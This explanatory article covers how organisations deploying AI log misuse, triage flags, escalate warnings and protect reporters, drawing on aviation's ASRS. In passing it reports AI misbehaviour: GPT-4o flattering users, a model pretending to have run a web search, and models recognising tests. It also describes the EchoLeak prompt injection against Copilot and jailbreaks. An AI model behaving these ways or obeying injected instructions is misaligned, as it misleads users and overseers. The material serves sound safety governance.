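# Misuse logs and escalation channels: how organisations that deploy AI record, report and learn from warning signs

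## What misuse logs and escalation channels are for

A misuse log is an organisation's structured record of suspected and confirmed misuse of an AI system, including failed attempts. An escalation channel is the agreed route for passing a warning from whoever notices it to someone with the authority to act. Civil aviation, nuclear power and the chemical industry have collected reports of accidents and close calls for many years. Organisations that work with AI started later and have not agreed on a common method. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compared the existing frameworks and found that they differ on what counts as an incident, how to classify one and what to report.

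Two kinds of organisation keep these records. A developer makes a model, and a deployer uses it in a product or a workplace. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, gives the example of an insurance company whose customer-service chatbot runs on OpenAI's GPT-5. OpenAI is the developer, the insurer is the deployer, and the insurer's customers are the users. A company can be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT.

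### Why testing before release is not enough

Developers test a model before release by giving it standard tasks and asking specialists to provoke it into bad behaviour, which is known as red-teaming. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, notes that most of this testing happens in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce the variety of real use. A model can also answer the same question differently when asked again, so passing a test once is weak evidence that it will behave well later.

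*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, gives three reasons why ordinary tests are a poor guide to how a model behaves in use. The tests cover too few of the things people do with a model. Testers pick many of the questions because they are hard or hostile, so they do not resemble ordinary traffic. And models can often recognise a test. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the material from every group of tests and 5.4% of real conversations. Because the model was asked to identify tests, this does not prove that it behaves better during them, but it does make a good score harder to trust.

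A trial can miss a rare failure that will occur regularly once a service is widely used. Suppose a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations. In a trial of 1 million, the expected number of occurrences is 0.1, so the chance of seeing at least one is about 10% (1 − e^−0.1 ≈ 0.095). In a service that handles 10 million conversations a day, the same failure will occur about once a day.

Testing before release can also miss common failures if nobody thought to test for them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive acts. The results of the prepared tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but no test in the release process measured flattery. OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday in April 2025.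 By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the fault clear, and on Monday the company began to withdraw the update.

Some failures don't show in any single answer. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that many of the most serious failures in working systems look plausible, arise between components and build up over many sessions. Their perspective paper does not estimate how common such failures are. For example, an assistant might store a customer's false statement in its memory one week and rely on it the next, and a tester who examines one reply at a time would see nothing wrong.

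An organisation has to keep monitoring its AI after release and record what it finds. Those records also improve the next round of tests. Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations to predict how often a new model would show different faults. They removed identifying details, cut conversations off at a user's message and had a newer model write the next reply. When a fault's rate later rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, this method had predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a test set of prompts that had caused trouble before. But across all 20 types of fault in GPT-5.4, it was no more accurate on average than assuming the new model would match the old one. In one type of fault, the model used a web-browsing tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000 and the actual rate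 was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers know the size of that error only because they kept measuring after release.

### The basic terms

The insurer's assistant supplies an everyday case of each term.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | An event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm | The assistant tells a customer that her policy covers flood damage. It does not, and she turns down other cover and later pays for the repairs herself. |
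| Near miss | An event that could have caused harm but did not | The assistant gives the same wrong answer, but a clerk reads the transcript and phones the customer in time. |
| Misuse | Use of an AI system by a person to do harm or to break the provider's rules | A man poses as other policyholders to coax their home addresses out of the assistant. |
| Flag | A signal from software, a user or a member of staff that something may need review | Software marks an account that has asked about thirty different policies in an hour. |
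| Triage | The first sorting of flags by seriousness and urgency | An analyst puts that account at the top of the morning's list and a complaint about the assistant's tone near the bottom. |
| Escalation | Passing a case to people with more authority or expertise inside the organisation | The analyst sends the case to the head of fraud, who can block the account. |
| Referral | Passing a case to an outside body | The insurer gives the file to the police. |

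Misuse and incidents overlap but are not the same. The man who hunts for addresses is misusing the assistant whether or not he gets any. His attempt is a near miss until he obtains an address and someone is harmed as a result, at which point it becomes an incident. Laws and public databases define these terms differently, and some count near misses as incidents.

Near misses belong in the log because they have the same causes as accidents. *Critical Steps in Learning From Incidents* (Drupsteen, Groeneweg and Zwetsloot, 2013), a study of workplace safety, treats both as results of similar failures, with the outcome depending on whether some defence happened to hold. In the flood example, the assistant was equally wrong both times, and the difference was whether an attentive clerk caught the error.

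### Where misuse sits among the causes of harm

Hoffmann, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), grouped the ways AI causes harm into six mechanisms. She derived them from more than 200 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely on press reports, and then tested them on a random sample of 200.

Three of the mechanisms involve intent. In harm by design, the developer builds a system for a harmful purpose, as with apps that turn photographs of real women into fake nudes. In misuse, a user applies a system to a harmful purpose that the developer did not intend. In 2023, for instance, users of the forum 4chan used a commercial voice generator from the company ElevenLabs to make hateful recordings in the voices of celebrities. In an attack, someone tampers with the system's workings, for example by wording a request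 so that it bypasses a chatbot's safeguards (a "jailbreak").

The other three can happen without anyone intending harm. An AI failure is an error, a malfunction or a biased result. A failure of human oversight occurs when the people responsible for catching such errors miss them. Integration harm occurs when a system works as intended but is used in the wrong setting. For example, Starbucks used scheduling software that matched shifts to predicted store traffic, which meant that employees' hours kept changing at short notice.

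In the random sample, 89 of the 200 incidents involved AI failures. Hoffmann could not tell whether another 48 were misuse or harm by design, because an outsider usually cannot see which model was used to make a fake image or a piece of malware. The figures count incidents that journalists reported, so they don't measure how often each kind of harm occurs. A developer's own log could help classify cases like those 48, because a company that can trace an output to an account on its service knows that its model produced the output, and often what the user asked for.

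The categories also overlap in practice. A person who jailbreaks a chatbot to get a phishing email has both attacked the system and misused it. The developer can't block all such requests, because a filter strict enough to stop phishing emails will also stop many honest ones. The difference lies in the sender's purpose, which a single request rarely reveals. A month of requests from one account may reveal it, if someone has kept them.

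### Three streams of warnings

There are three kinds of warning about an AI system, and organisations often collect them all in one inbox. Some are about users who misuse the system, and others are about a system that misbehaves although nobody meant harm. The rest come from staff who think their own organisation is making a bad decision.

Misuse and attacks belong to the first stream, where the natural response is to investigate a person and perhaps close an account. AI failures, lapses of oversight and integration harms belong to the second, where the remedy is to fix the software or the way people work with it. If the insurer treats every odd conversation as misuse, it will suspend customers who only ran into a fault, while treating them all as faults would lead engineers to block the wording used by the man looking for an address and leave him free to try again. His case needs an entry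 in both streams, because he meant harm and the assistant should never have given out an address.

Staff concerns do not fit CSET's scheme because they are about decisions and may be raised before any harm exists. Suppose the insurer's management decides to launch the assistant before the privacy review is finished, and an engineer objects. No user has broken a rule and no software has failed. If her objection goes into the ordinary queue, it may well go to the manager who made the decision, so it needs a separate route. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the published safety frameworks of eleven AI developers and found that four clearly described a staff escalation route, while six had a clear channel for user reports. The companies may do more internally than they publish.

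### The learning cycle

A log is worth keeping only if the organisation acts on its entries. The full cycle has seven steps: detect, record, triage, escalate, analyse, change and check. Drupsteen and colleagues studied a similar sequence of 11 steps in four stages. They treated each step as dependent on the one before, because nobody can write sound recommendations about an accident that nobody analysed, and so they multiplied the success rates of successive stages. By the same arithmetic, an organisation that does each of the seven steps properly nine times in ten learns 0.9^7, or about 48%, of what it could have learned.

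When detection fails, the organisation has nothing to investigate and may take the lack of reports as a sign that all is well. ESReDA's *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), a set of guidelines from a European association of safety specialists, warns of managers who admire a low incident rate that is low only because incidents go unreported.

If someone notices an event but nobody writes it down, people who come later can't learn about it. SecurityWeek reported that in August 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found a batch of test transcripts that its first review had missed, and that a scan of them revealed a break-in to an outside party's system in January.

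Triage matters because software that monitors a busy service raises more alerts than people can read carefully. Without triage, an alert about a user hunting for someone's address waits behind forty complaints about tone. The analyst who spots that alert can't block the user without escalating the case.

A warning can reach decision-makers without changing their decision. Before the GPT-4o update was released, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. The people deciding on the launch weighed this against the good test results and went ahead, which OpenAI later described as the wrong call. The testers' doubts had little influence because the company did not yet treat faults of personality or tone as grounds for stopping a launch.

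Analysis means looking at cases together as well as individually. Hoffmann recounts how the testing company ETS used voice-recognition software to look for people who sat an English test on behalf of UK visa applicants. Over three years the software flagged 97% of the recordings. Two members of staff had to agree before a result counted as invalid, and they judged more than half of the flagged tests invalid. The government cancelled visas based on those results. Staff reviewed every flagged case, but nobody seems to have questioned the overall rate of 97%, which pointed to a problem with the software.

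Even a good analysis can go unused. "Analysis is not learning," as ESReDA puts it; somebody has to change the system or the way people work. When nothing visibly changes, staff come to think their reports go nowhere and stop filing them, so a failure at the sixth step reduces the number of reports at the first.

Organisations seem to be worst at the last step, checking whether the change worked. Drupsteen and colleagues surveyed Dutch safety professionals, receiving 303 usable responses, and carried out case studies of three companies. They found that organisations made limited use of what they could learn from incidents, especially at the evaluation stage. The survey collected people's opinions of their own employers and concerned industrial safety, so it is at most weak evidence about AI companies. OpenAI removed the immediate fault by withdrawing the update, then began adding tests for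 sycophancy to its release process so that it could catch the fault if it came back.

### Who sees what

No one party can run the whole cycle alone, because the knowledge it needs is spread over at least three.

The developer sees how its model behaves across many customers. If the trick that worked on the insurer's assistant turns up the same week at a bank and a travel agency, only the developer is well placed to notice. But it knows much less about the settings in which its model is used. According to earlier research cited by Rao and colleagues, developers don't know how others use their model unless a deployer monitors that use, or hears about it from a customer, and passes the information on. A developer's own studies can also leave this use out. The ChatGPT sample that Williams and colleagues used excluded business accounts and all traffic from the interface through which other companies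 build products on OpenAI's models, so it would normally leave out an assistant like the insurer's.

The deployer knows the setting, so it can spot errors that the developer would miss. An insurer can check a fluent, courteous reply about flood cover against the policy and see a false promise where the developer would see a success. But the insurer cannot tell whether other companies have had the same trouble, and it may not be free to share what it has. Activity logs can contain personal data that a company may not lawfully pass on without consent, and confidentiality agreements with business customers can also block sharing. Those who do want to report may not know where to go. Rao and colleagues record that a participant at workshops the US institute held in 2025 said it was still unclear where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw.

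The people affected by a harm see it, sometimes long before anyone else does. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. They add that developers and deployers may both be unable to detect harm that is spread thinly over many people, so detection then depends on those people reporting it.

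Arkansas's Medicaid programme introduced an algorithm to set the hours of home care for people with disabilities. It drastically cut many people's hours although their health had not changed, and complaints kept coming. The algorithm mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy and miscalculated the hours of more than 19% of beneficiaries. Neither the agency nor the vendor found the error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. Hoffmann concludes that deployers should run a complaints procedure in which a person reviews the machine's decision, so that those affected can be heard without going to court.

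## How suspected misuse is detected and what a log entry contains

Complaints like those in Arkansas come from people who have already been hurt. Software can flag suspected misuse earlier, during a conversation, and large AI developers use it as their first method of detection.

### Where flags come from

The software is usually a classifier, a program that sorts material into categories such as "asks for help with fraud" and "harmless". Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes the classifiers on Claude.ai, the company's chat service, as Claude models with special instructions or extra training. Several can run at once during a conversation, each detecting one type of violation.

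Anthropic also uses hash matching to detect sexual images of children. It computes a short code from each uploaded image and looks for that code in databases of known illegal images. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the US clearing house for such material, between January and June 2026. Hash matching led to 12,614 of them, and a classifier for images not yet in any database led to 2,018. Another 193 concerned dangers such as grooming and trafficking, and Anthropic does not explain the remaining 254. Matching a known image requires almost no judgement, but there is no similar database for detecting someone who is trying to find a stranger's address, so a classifier has to infer the person's purpose from their words.

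A check that runs during a conversation has to be fast and use little computation. Sidhu and colleagues describe slower checks that follow it: classifiers that use more computation on conversations already flagged, and monitors that periodically review stored logs. These slower checks can consider an account's messages together, so the man seeking addresses from the insurer would stand out by his thirtieth policy number.

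Counting flags by account helps for the same reason. Suppose software wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand. A customer who has 100 harmless conversations in a month has about a 10% chance of at least one false flag, but only about a 1 in 6,700 chance of three or more. So three flags on one account are worth reviewing even if one is not. This calculation assumes that each mistake is independent of the last, which isn't true for a crime novelist who asks about poisons every day and may be wrongly flagged each time for the same reason.

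Filtering requests with simple rules before a model checks them saves money but misses some attacks. *Escalate or Close* (2026) measures this trade-off for attacks on websites, which differ from chatbot misuse but arrive in similar volumes. At ten million requests a day, having a fast model called Jev check every request would cost about $93,000 a year. Adding the rules reduced that cost because only 20% of harmless requests then reached Jev. The combination still escalated at least 89% of the attacks in every family held back for testing. However, it escalated only 73% of a set of recent exploits, compared with 98% for Jev alone. It escalated only 29% of attempts to get round a login, because the rules gave most of them the same score as ordinary traffic, so they never reached Jev.

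People notice many problems that software misses. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of thousands of generative AI incidents with the same number from Microsoft's other cloud services. All were resolved incidents from Microsoft's internal database for June 2020 to February 2024. The researchers identified the generative AI incidents by the service involved or by words such as "GPT" in the title. Engineers, customers and other people had reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, against 13.7% of the others. Automatic alarms were also less reliable for generative AI, where 11.0% were false, compared with 3.8% for the other services. Of the generative AI incidents that people reported, 6.6% were false alarms.

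The gap arose partly because the services were new. Nearly half were still in development or preview, and engineers had often adapted their monitors from tools built for other kinds of software. The gap may well have narrowed since early 2024.

The 38.3% is also not a figure for misuse. Among the serious incidents the researchers read closely, 49.8% were slow or failing services and 35.7% were failed deployments. Bad output made up the other 14.5%, including the 3.8% in which a content filter had let harmful material through or blocked something innocent. Customers complain when a service is down, but a man who gets a stranger's address from a chatbot won't report it, and the stranger may never learn where he got it. Complaints therefore probably reveal faults better than misuse, and a complaint form that only account holders can open excludes many victims.

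Complaints also take longer to reach the right team. In the Microsoft data, 14.3% of the generative AI incidents that people reported had to be transferred to another team, against 9.3% of those that monitors raised, partly because an automatic ticket names the failing service. A form can supply some of the missing detail. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that OpenAI's users can include a conversation's ID with their feedback, which lets the company find the matching logs. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* also recommends watching for sudden rises in user reports alongside shifts in classifier confidence.

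Staff raise some flags while doing other work, as when the clerk caught the wrong answer about flood cover. Larger companies also employ people to look for misuse. Anthropic has such a team, and its *Threat Intelligence* draws on leads from detection tools, the company's enforcement staff, outside intelligence partners and public sources.

Outside researchers can find weaknesses before criminals do. In 2025, researchers at Aim Labs showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, send out confidential data without the victim clicking on anything. Monitoring that relied on user complaints would have missed this. Aim Labs reported the flaw, known as EchoLeak, and Microsoft fixed it. Of the eleven developers whose safety frameworks Sidhu and colleagues reviewed, eight clearly offered bug bounties, which are payments for reporting such flaws,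 though many of these programmes concern ordinary security holes more than a model's behaviour.

### Rare threats and false flags

Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations, and 10 of them contain a real threat, such as a user planning an attack. A classifier catches 90% of the threats and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other conversations, rates that would both look good in a test.

The classifier finds 9 of the 10 threats. It also flags 0.1% of the other 9,999,990 conversations, or about 10,000. A flagged conversation picked at random has a 9 in 10,009 chance of being a real threat, or about 0.09%. Reading all the flagged conversations at five minutes each would take more than 800 hours.

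The classifier still narrows the search a great deal, from one threat per million conversations to about one per 1,100 flags. Most of the flags are false because threats are so rare. If one conversation in a thousand broke a rule, the same classifier would produce 9,000 true flags and 9,990 false ones, so nearly half would be correct. A company needs some idea of how common the misuse is to judge whether a false-alarm rate is acceptable.

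To get from 10,009 flags to a list that investigators can work through, the company needs a second review. How good it must be is easiest to see in odds. A check has a likelihood ratio, which is the rate at which it flags threats divided by the rate at which it flags harmless conversations. For the classifier this is 0.9 / 0.001 = 900. Multiplying the starting odds by the ratio gives the new odds:

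1 to 1,000,000 × 900 ≈ 1 to 1,100

For half of the remaining cases to be real, the odds have to reach 1 to 1, so the second review needs a ratio of about 1,100. If it keeps 90% of the real threats, it can let through only about 0.08% of the false flags. The table gives the results for some other rates, also assuming that the second review keeps 90% of the real threats.

| Share of false flags that the second review lets through | False cases left | Real threats left (average) | Share of cases that are real |
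|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 8.1 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 100 | 8.1 | 7.5% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 8.1 | 45% |

Each stage also misses some real threats. If two successive checks each catch 90% of the threats that reach them, together they catch 81%, so on average they miss about two of the ten.

These calculations assume that the two checks make their mistakes independently. *Agentic Security* (2026), a paper on using language models to test computer systems for weaknesses, points out that two checks built on the same family of models tend to fail on the same inputs. Suppose the second review repeats the classifier's mistake on just one false flag in ten and otherwise performs as in the last row of the table. About 1,000 false cases then remain instead of 10, and the share of remaining cases that are real falls from 45% to below 1%. If the second review always repeats the first one's answer, it only adds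 delay. A company therefore gains little by asking the same model again in different words. It is better to give the second reviewer information the classifier lacked, such as the account's history, or to use a human reviewer.

Human reviewers are expensive, though. According to the calculation in *Escalate or Close*, when a fast model flags 0.1% of harmless traffic, the second check costs more in total than the first if each examination costs more than about three cents. Five minutes of an analyst's time costs far more than that. The work is also hard on reviewers, and Microsoft advises rotating staff who handle harmful material and scheduling breaks for them.

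A company can shorten the queue by making the classifier less sensitive, but the classifier will then miss more threats. Sidhu and colleagues recommend writing down how many false alarms and missed threats the company will tolerate, and checking those limits again whenever the model changes. They would let software merge duplicate alerts or sort the queue, but never hide a high-severity alert.

### What a count of bans measures

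Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans in each six-month period. The 2024 figures come from its *Platform Security* (2025), the early 2025 figures from its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), and the late 2025 figures from a later Anthropic update. The 2026 figures come from the same report as the child-safety figures.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals |
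|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold in the first half of 2026, but misuse may not have risen. The company will ban more accounts if its service grows, its detection improves or its rules widen, even if people behave no worse than before.

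The count now seems to include bans under more rules. In the first two reports, Anthropic tied bans to its Usage Policy, which says what people may not do with Claude. Since the second half of 2025, it has also named its terms of service and its policy on supported regions. Anthropic tells users that it may ban an account created from an unsupported location, which need not involve misuse. The company doesn't break the bans down by reason, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 11.4 million were for fraud, hacking or other harmful activity. They also can't tell how many people were banned, since one person can open many accounts.

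The appeals are also hard to interpret. They came to only about 3.5% of bans, and people who think they have done nothing wrong are presumably more likely to appeal than people who know they have, so the 10.6% overturn rate can't be applied to all bans. Some wrongly banned users will have left without appealing, so the 42,000 overturned bans, equal to about 0.4% of bans in the same period, are probably best read as a rough lower limit on the errors. The overturn rate had been close to 3% for a year before it tripled, and the company would have reason to investigate whether the new bans were less accurate or a different sort of user was appealing.

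Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but did not say whether those were all of them. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations in seven areas, from surveillance to biological misuse, and warns that these are the most notable cases, not typical ones. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports an estimate from Anthropic's stock-market filing that customers who broke its rules brought in 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If the estimate is right, paying customers break the rules too, not only throwaway accounts that never pay.

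To learn how common misuse is, a company would need people to check a random sample of conversations, flagged or not. That would work for common kinds of misuse but would probably miss the rarest threats, as a trial before release would.

### The fields of a good entry

A log entry has to let a colleague who wasn't there understand the case months later. A good one has nine fields: the time, the model version, the system instructions, the inputs and outputs, the tools and permissions, how someone noticed, the actual and possible harm, the writer's confidence, and the action taken.

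Two proposals cover much of this list. In *AI Incidents*, a paper for CSET, Dixon and Frase (2025) designed a form that companies would have to send to an authority. They drew its parts from about a dozen AI databases and frameworks and from reporting systems in transport, health care and cybersecurity. Ezell and colleagues looked at AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as a browser or a bank account, and asked what an investigator would need in order to find out why one went wrong.

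| Field | CSET's form for reports to an authority | Data to keep about AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Start and end dates | A timestamp for each logged step |
| Model version | Published descriptions of the model, system and training data | Exact model and system version, settings, and a log of changes |
| System instructions | Not a separate item | Full text |
| Inputs and outputs | Not a separate item | Prompts, outside material, the model's written reasoning, answers and actions |
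| Tools and permissions | Not a separate item | Each tool's version, what it allowed, how the agent got access, and any errors |
| How someone noticed | The reporter's identity, where the rules ask for it | Not among the listed data |
| Harm | Incident or near miss, seven types of harm and seven severity factors | Not among the listed data |
| Confidence | Not a separate item | Not among the listed data |
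| Action taken | The response, such as a fix or a shutdown | Later changes appear in the log of changes |

CSET's form is better at recording how a failure harmed people, in terms that let an authority compare a hospital's case with a bank's. It also asks which safeguards were already in place, and it covers near misses because they can show what prevented the harm. But it would rarely explain a failure, because a published description of a model covers its general behaviour, and an investigator needs to know what the model did at the time. Ezell and colleagues cover that evidence but not the harm, so an organisation's own log needs to record both.

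The system instructions matter in a log entry because the deployer can change them without changing the model. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI traced this to a change in the instructions that Grok received with every conversation. An investigator who had only the users' messages and Grok's replies might have spent weeks looking for the cause in the training data.

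An AI agent's tools and permissions determine how much damage its mistakes can do. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent that had remote access to a user's computer and made changes that left the machine unusable. With read-only access, the same error would have been a near miss.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and that text can reveal a plan or a false assumption. Investigators should treat it only as a clue, because the reasoning does not always match the process that produced the answer.

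Public accounts of EchoLeak show that Copilot's filters failed to stop a malicious email, but not exactly why Copilot followed the email's instructions or whether Microsoft's fix was adequate. According to Ezell and colleagues, working that out would take the email itself, the prompts passed between Copilot's parts, the model's reasoning and the records of the fix.

Neither proposal includes the confidence field, but Sidhu and colleagues' reporting template asks the writer to mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown. It also asks the writer to keep the description of what the system did separate from the suspected causes. A guess recorded as fact on the first day can mislead everyone who reads the file later. The template has separate dates for when an incident began and when someone detected it, which shows how long the organisation was unaware.

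### A complete entry

The following entry is fictional. It records the case of the man who used the insurer's assistant to look for addresses.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and type | 2026-0417. Misuse. Near miss for now, to be reviewed when the policyholder has replied. |
| Time | Monday 12 October 2026. First message 09:14. Software flag 10:02. Address disclosed 10:05. Analyst opened the flag 10:40. Account suspended 10:52. All times known. |
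| Model version | Customer assistant 3.2, running on the developer's model release of 2 September. No change to either since 28 September. |
| System instructions | Version 14. They tell the assistant to confirm a caller's name and policy number before discussing a policy. They do not mention addresses. |
| Inputs and outputs | The user gave 31 policy numbers with matching names and claimed each time to be the holder. The assistant refused to give an address 30 times. It gave the 31st in full after the user asked where a replacement card would go. Full transcript in the restricted store. |
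| Tools and permissions | Customer-record search, read-only, covering all policyholders. The tool did not check whether the signed-in user held the policy. |
| How noticed | Automatic rule: thirty different policies from one account within an hour. |
| Actual harm | One address disclosed. No further harm known. |
| Possible harm | Stalking, burglary or identity fraud against one person. The same method could have exposed any policyholder whose name and number the user had. |
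| Confidence | High that he was impersonating people. Low on who he is, because someone may have stolen the account. Purpose unknown. Source of the 31 policy numbers unknown. |
| Action taken | Head of fraud suspended the account. Engineering limited the search tool to the signed-in customer's own record at 15:30. Customer services phoned the policyholder and left a message. Privacy officer is deciding whether the law requires a notification. Next review 26 October. |

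The times in this entry are more useful than a single date. The rule worked, but the times show that the address went out three minutes after the flag and 35 minutes before anyone read the flag. Automatically pausing the account at the thirtieth policy would have helped, but a faster classifier would not have. The unknown source of the policy numbers is also worth recording because it may point to an earlier, unnoticed leak.

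The entry keeps the facts separate from the decisions based on them. People will start from this record when they separately decide how serious the case is, whether to tell the police, and how engineers should retest the request about the replacement card.

### Privacy and retention

A complete log is also a store of private conversations. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and nearly all the people whose conversations are logged have done nothing wrong. In the worked example, about 10,000 of the 10,009 conversations a reviewer might open are innocent. Microsoft acknowledges that privacy settings limit the records available to investigators, and advises companies to agree on a compromise between privacy and investigators' needs before an incident occurs.

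The simplest protection is to delete conversations quickly. According to Ezell and colleagues, in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a violation of its usage policies. Under a rule like that, the company keeps the nine threats its classifier caught but deletes the one it missed after a month, along with all the harmless conversations. If a victim complains in the sixth week, the company can no longer find out what happened or why its classifier failed.

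Ezell and colleagues suggest storing logs for a default period that the company can extend when a case needs investigation. They suggest longer storage from the start in riskier settings, such as when an agent can spend a user's money. The company has to extend the period before the logs are deleted, so somebody must have the authority to order an extension on the day a complaint arrives.

OpenAI and Anthropic also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. If the insurer had signed one, the developer would have no transcript of the address hunter, and the insurer's log would be the only record. Ezell and colleagues would limit who can get these agreements, because a customer who means harm would want one.

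Removing names from a log protects people but can hide the pattern an investigator needs. Without names and policy numbers, the 31 impersonations in the fictional entry look like one customer asking the same question 31 times. A company can avoid this by replacing each name with a code that stays the same throughout the log and storing the key separately. The analyst can then see that 31 different people are involved without learning who they are, and the head of fraud can use the key to identify the person whose address was disclosed.

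Replacing names with codes does not fully protect people's identities. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from disguised or aggregated data. A woman who mentions her job, her village and a rare illness has more or less identified herself, even if a code replaces her name. Companies therefore also need to limit who can open the transcripts. Sidhu and colleagues recommend granting access by role, automatically recording everyone who opens a transcript, and using storage that reveals any later changes. Tight access can slow down an urgent case, so an analyst on the night shift needs a way to open a transcript in an emergency, with someone checking the reason the next morning.

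Analysts can answer many questions about misuse without reading any conversations. To find out whether attempts to extract addresses rose after a model update, an analyst needs only weekly counts by type of misuse and model version. Software can produce these from the logs and leave out counts below a threshold, such as ten, so that no row describes only a handful of people. The company can keep the counts for years after deleting the conversations behind them.

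Even counts can help identify someone when a reader compares two of them. If one table shows 24 flags for a whole company and another shows a total of 23 for all departments except legal, then someone in legal set off a flag. In a small department, colleagues may guess who. The analyst has to check each new table against those already released, or add small random errors to the numbers so that subtracting one from another no longer gives the exact difference.

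Aggregate analysis also can't find a lone attacker, because it is designed to hide individuals. A threat that appears once in a million conversations will not noticeably change a weekly total. For those cases the company still needs to keep full transcripts of flagged conversations in a small store that few people can open, with a deletion date for each transcript.

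## Protecting people who report mistakes: the lesson of aviation

An employee who pastes a confidential contract into a public chatbot, or closes a flag after reading the wrong transcript, may leave nothing in the log that an analyst would notice. The employer will probably learn of the mistake only if the employee admits it, and people who expect punishment tend to keep quiet. In blame-free reporting, an organisation tries to solve this problem by promising not to punish honest mistakes that people disclose. US aviation has run the best-known scheme of this kind for fifty years.

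### How the Aviation Safety Reporting System works

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descending through cloud towards Dulles Airport, near Washington, hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet too early. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but the industry had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

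The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting programme in May 1975 and offered to waive penalties for people who reported promptly. Pilots and others were wary of it because the agency collecting their reports could also punish them. *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, which Reynard wrote while directing the system that replaced the programme, says this distrust led the FAA to turn to NASA, a research agency with no power to discipline anyone. The new system, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), opened in April 1976. The FAA pays for it, but NASA doesn't let the system's analysts hold continuing jobs with the FAA or the airlines.

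FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describe how NASA handles a report:

1. A pilot, controller, flight attendant, mechanic or anyone else fills in a form. A strip at the top holds the person's name and contact details.
2. Staff look for accidents and crimes. They send those reports, names included, to the investigators responsible, and the reporter loses the system's protection.
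3. Two analysts screen each report within five working days and decide how urgently to handle it. An analyst may phone the reporter to clear up a point.
4. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it to the reporter without keeping a copy.
5. Analysts remove anything that could identify the people involved, and combine reports of the same event.
6. Selected reports go into a public database, and NASA destroys the originals. According to FAA's *Business Rules*, the database takes in less than 20% of what people submit.

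The strip lets a pilot prove that she filed a report even though NASA no longer knows who she is. If the FAA learns of her error from another source, such as radar records, it can still open a case and find that she broke a rule. She then produces the stamped strip, and the FAA imposes no fine and does not suspend her licence, provided that she meets four conditions:

- The violation was "inadvertent and not deliberate".
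- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a sign that she lacks the competence or qualifications for her work.
- The FAA has not found her guilty of another violation in the five years before the event.
- She can prove that she sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or within 10 days of when she became aware of it or should have.

Air traffic controllers come under a separate programme with its own terms.

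Reynard distinguishes two promises in this arrangement. The first is that the FAA will not ask NASA for anyone's identity or use a report against anyone, except in cases of crimes or accidents. The second is that it will waive penalties. He thought a reporting system might succeed without the waiver but not without the first promise. The FAA says nobody has breached the system's confidentiality while NASA has run it.

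NASA can't order a repair itself, but when a report describes a continuing hazard, it removes the identifying details and alerts someone who can fix it. It sends Alert Bulletins for urgent problems and For Your Information notices for lesser ones, and discusses some of both in a monthly call with the FAA. After one such notice in 2023, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge a painted X on a closed stretch of pavement and move it closer to the runway, so that crews would not mistake the area for a taxiway.

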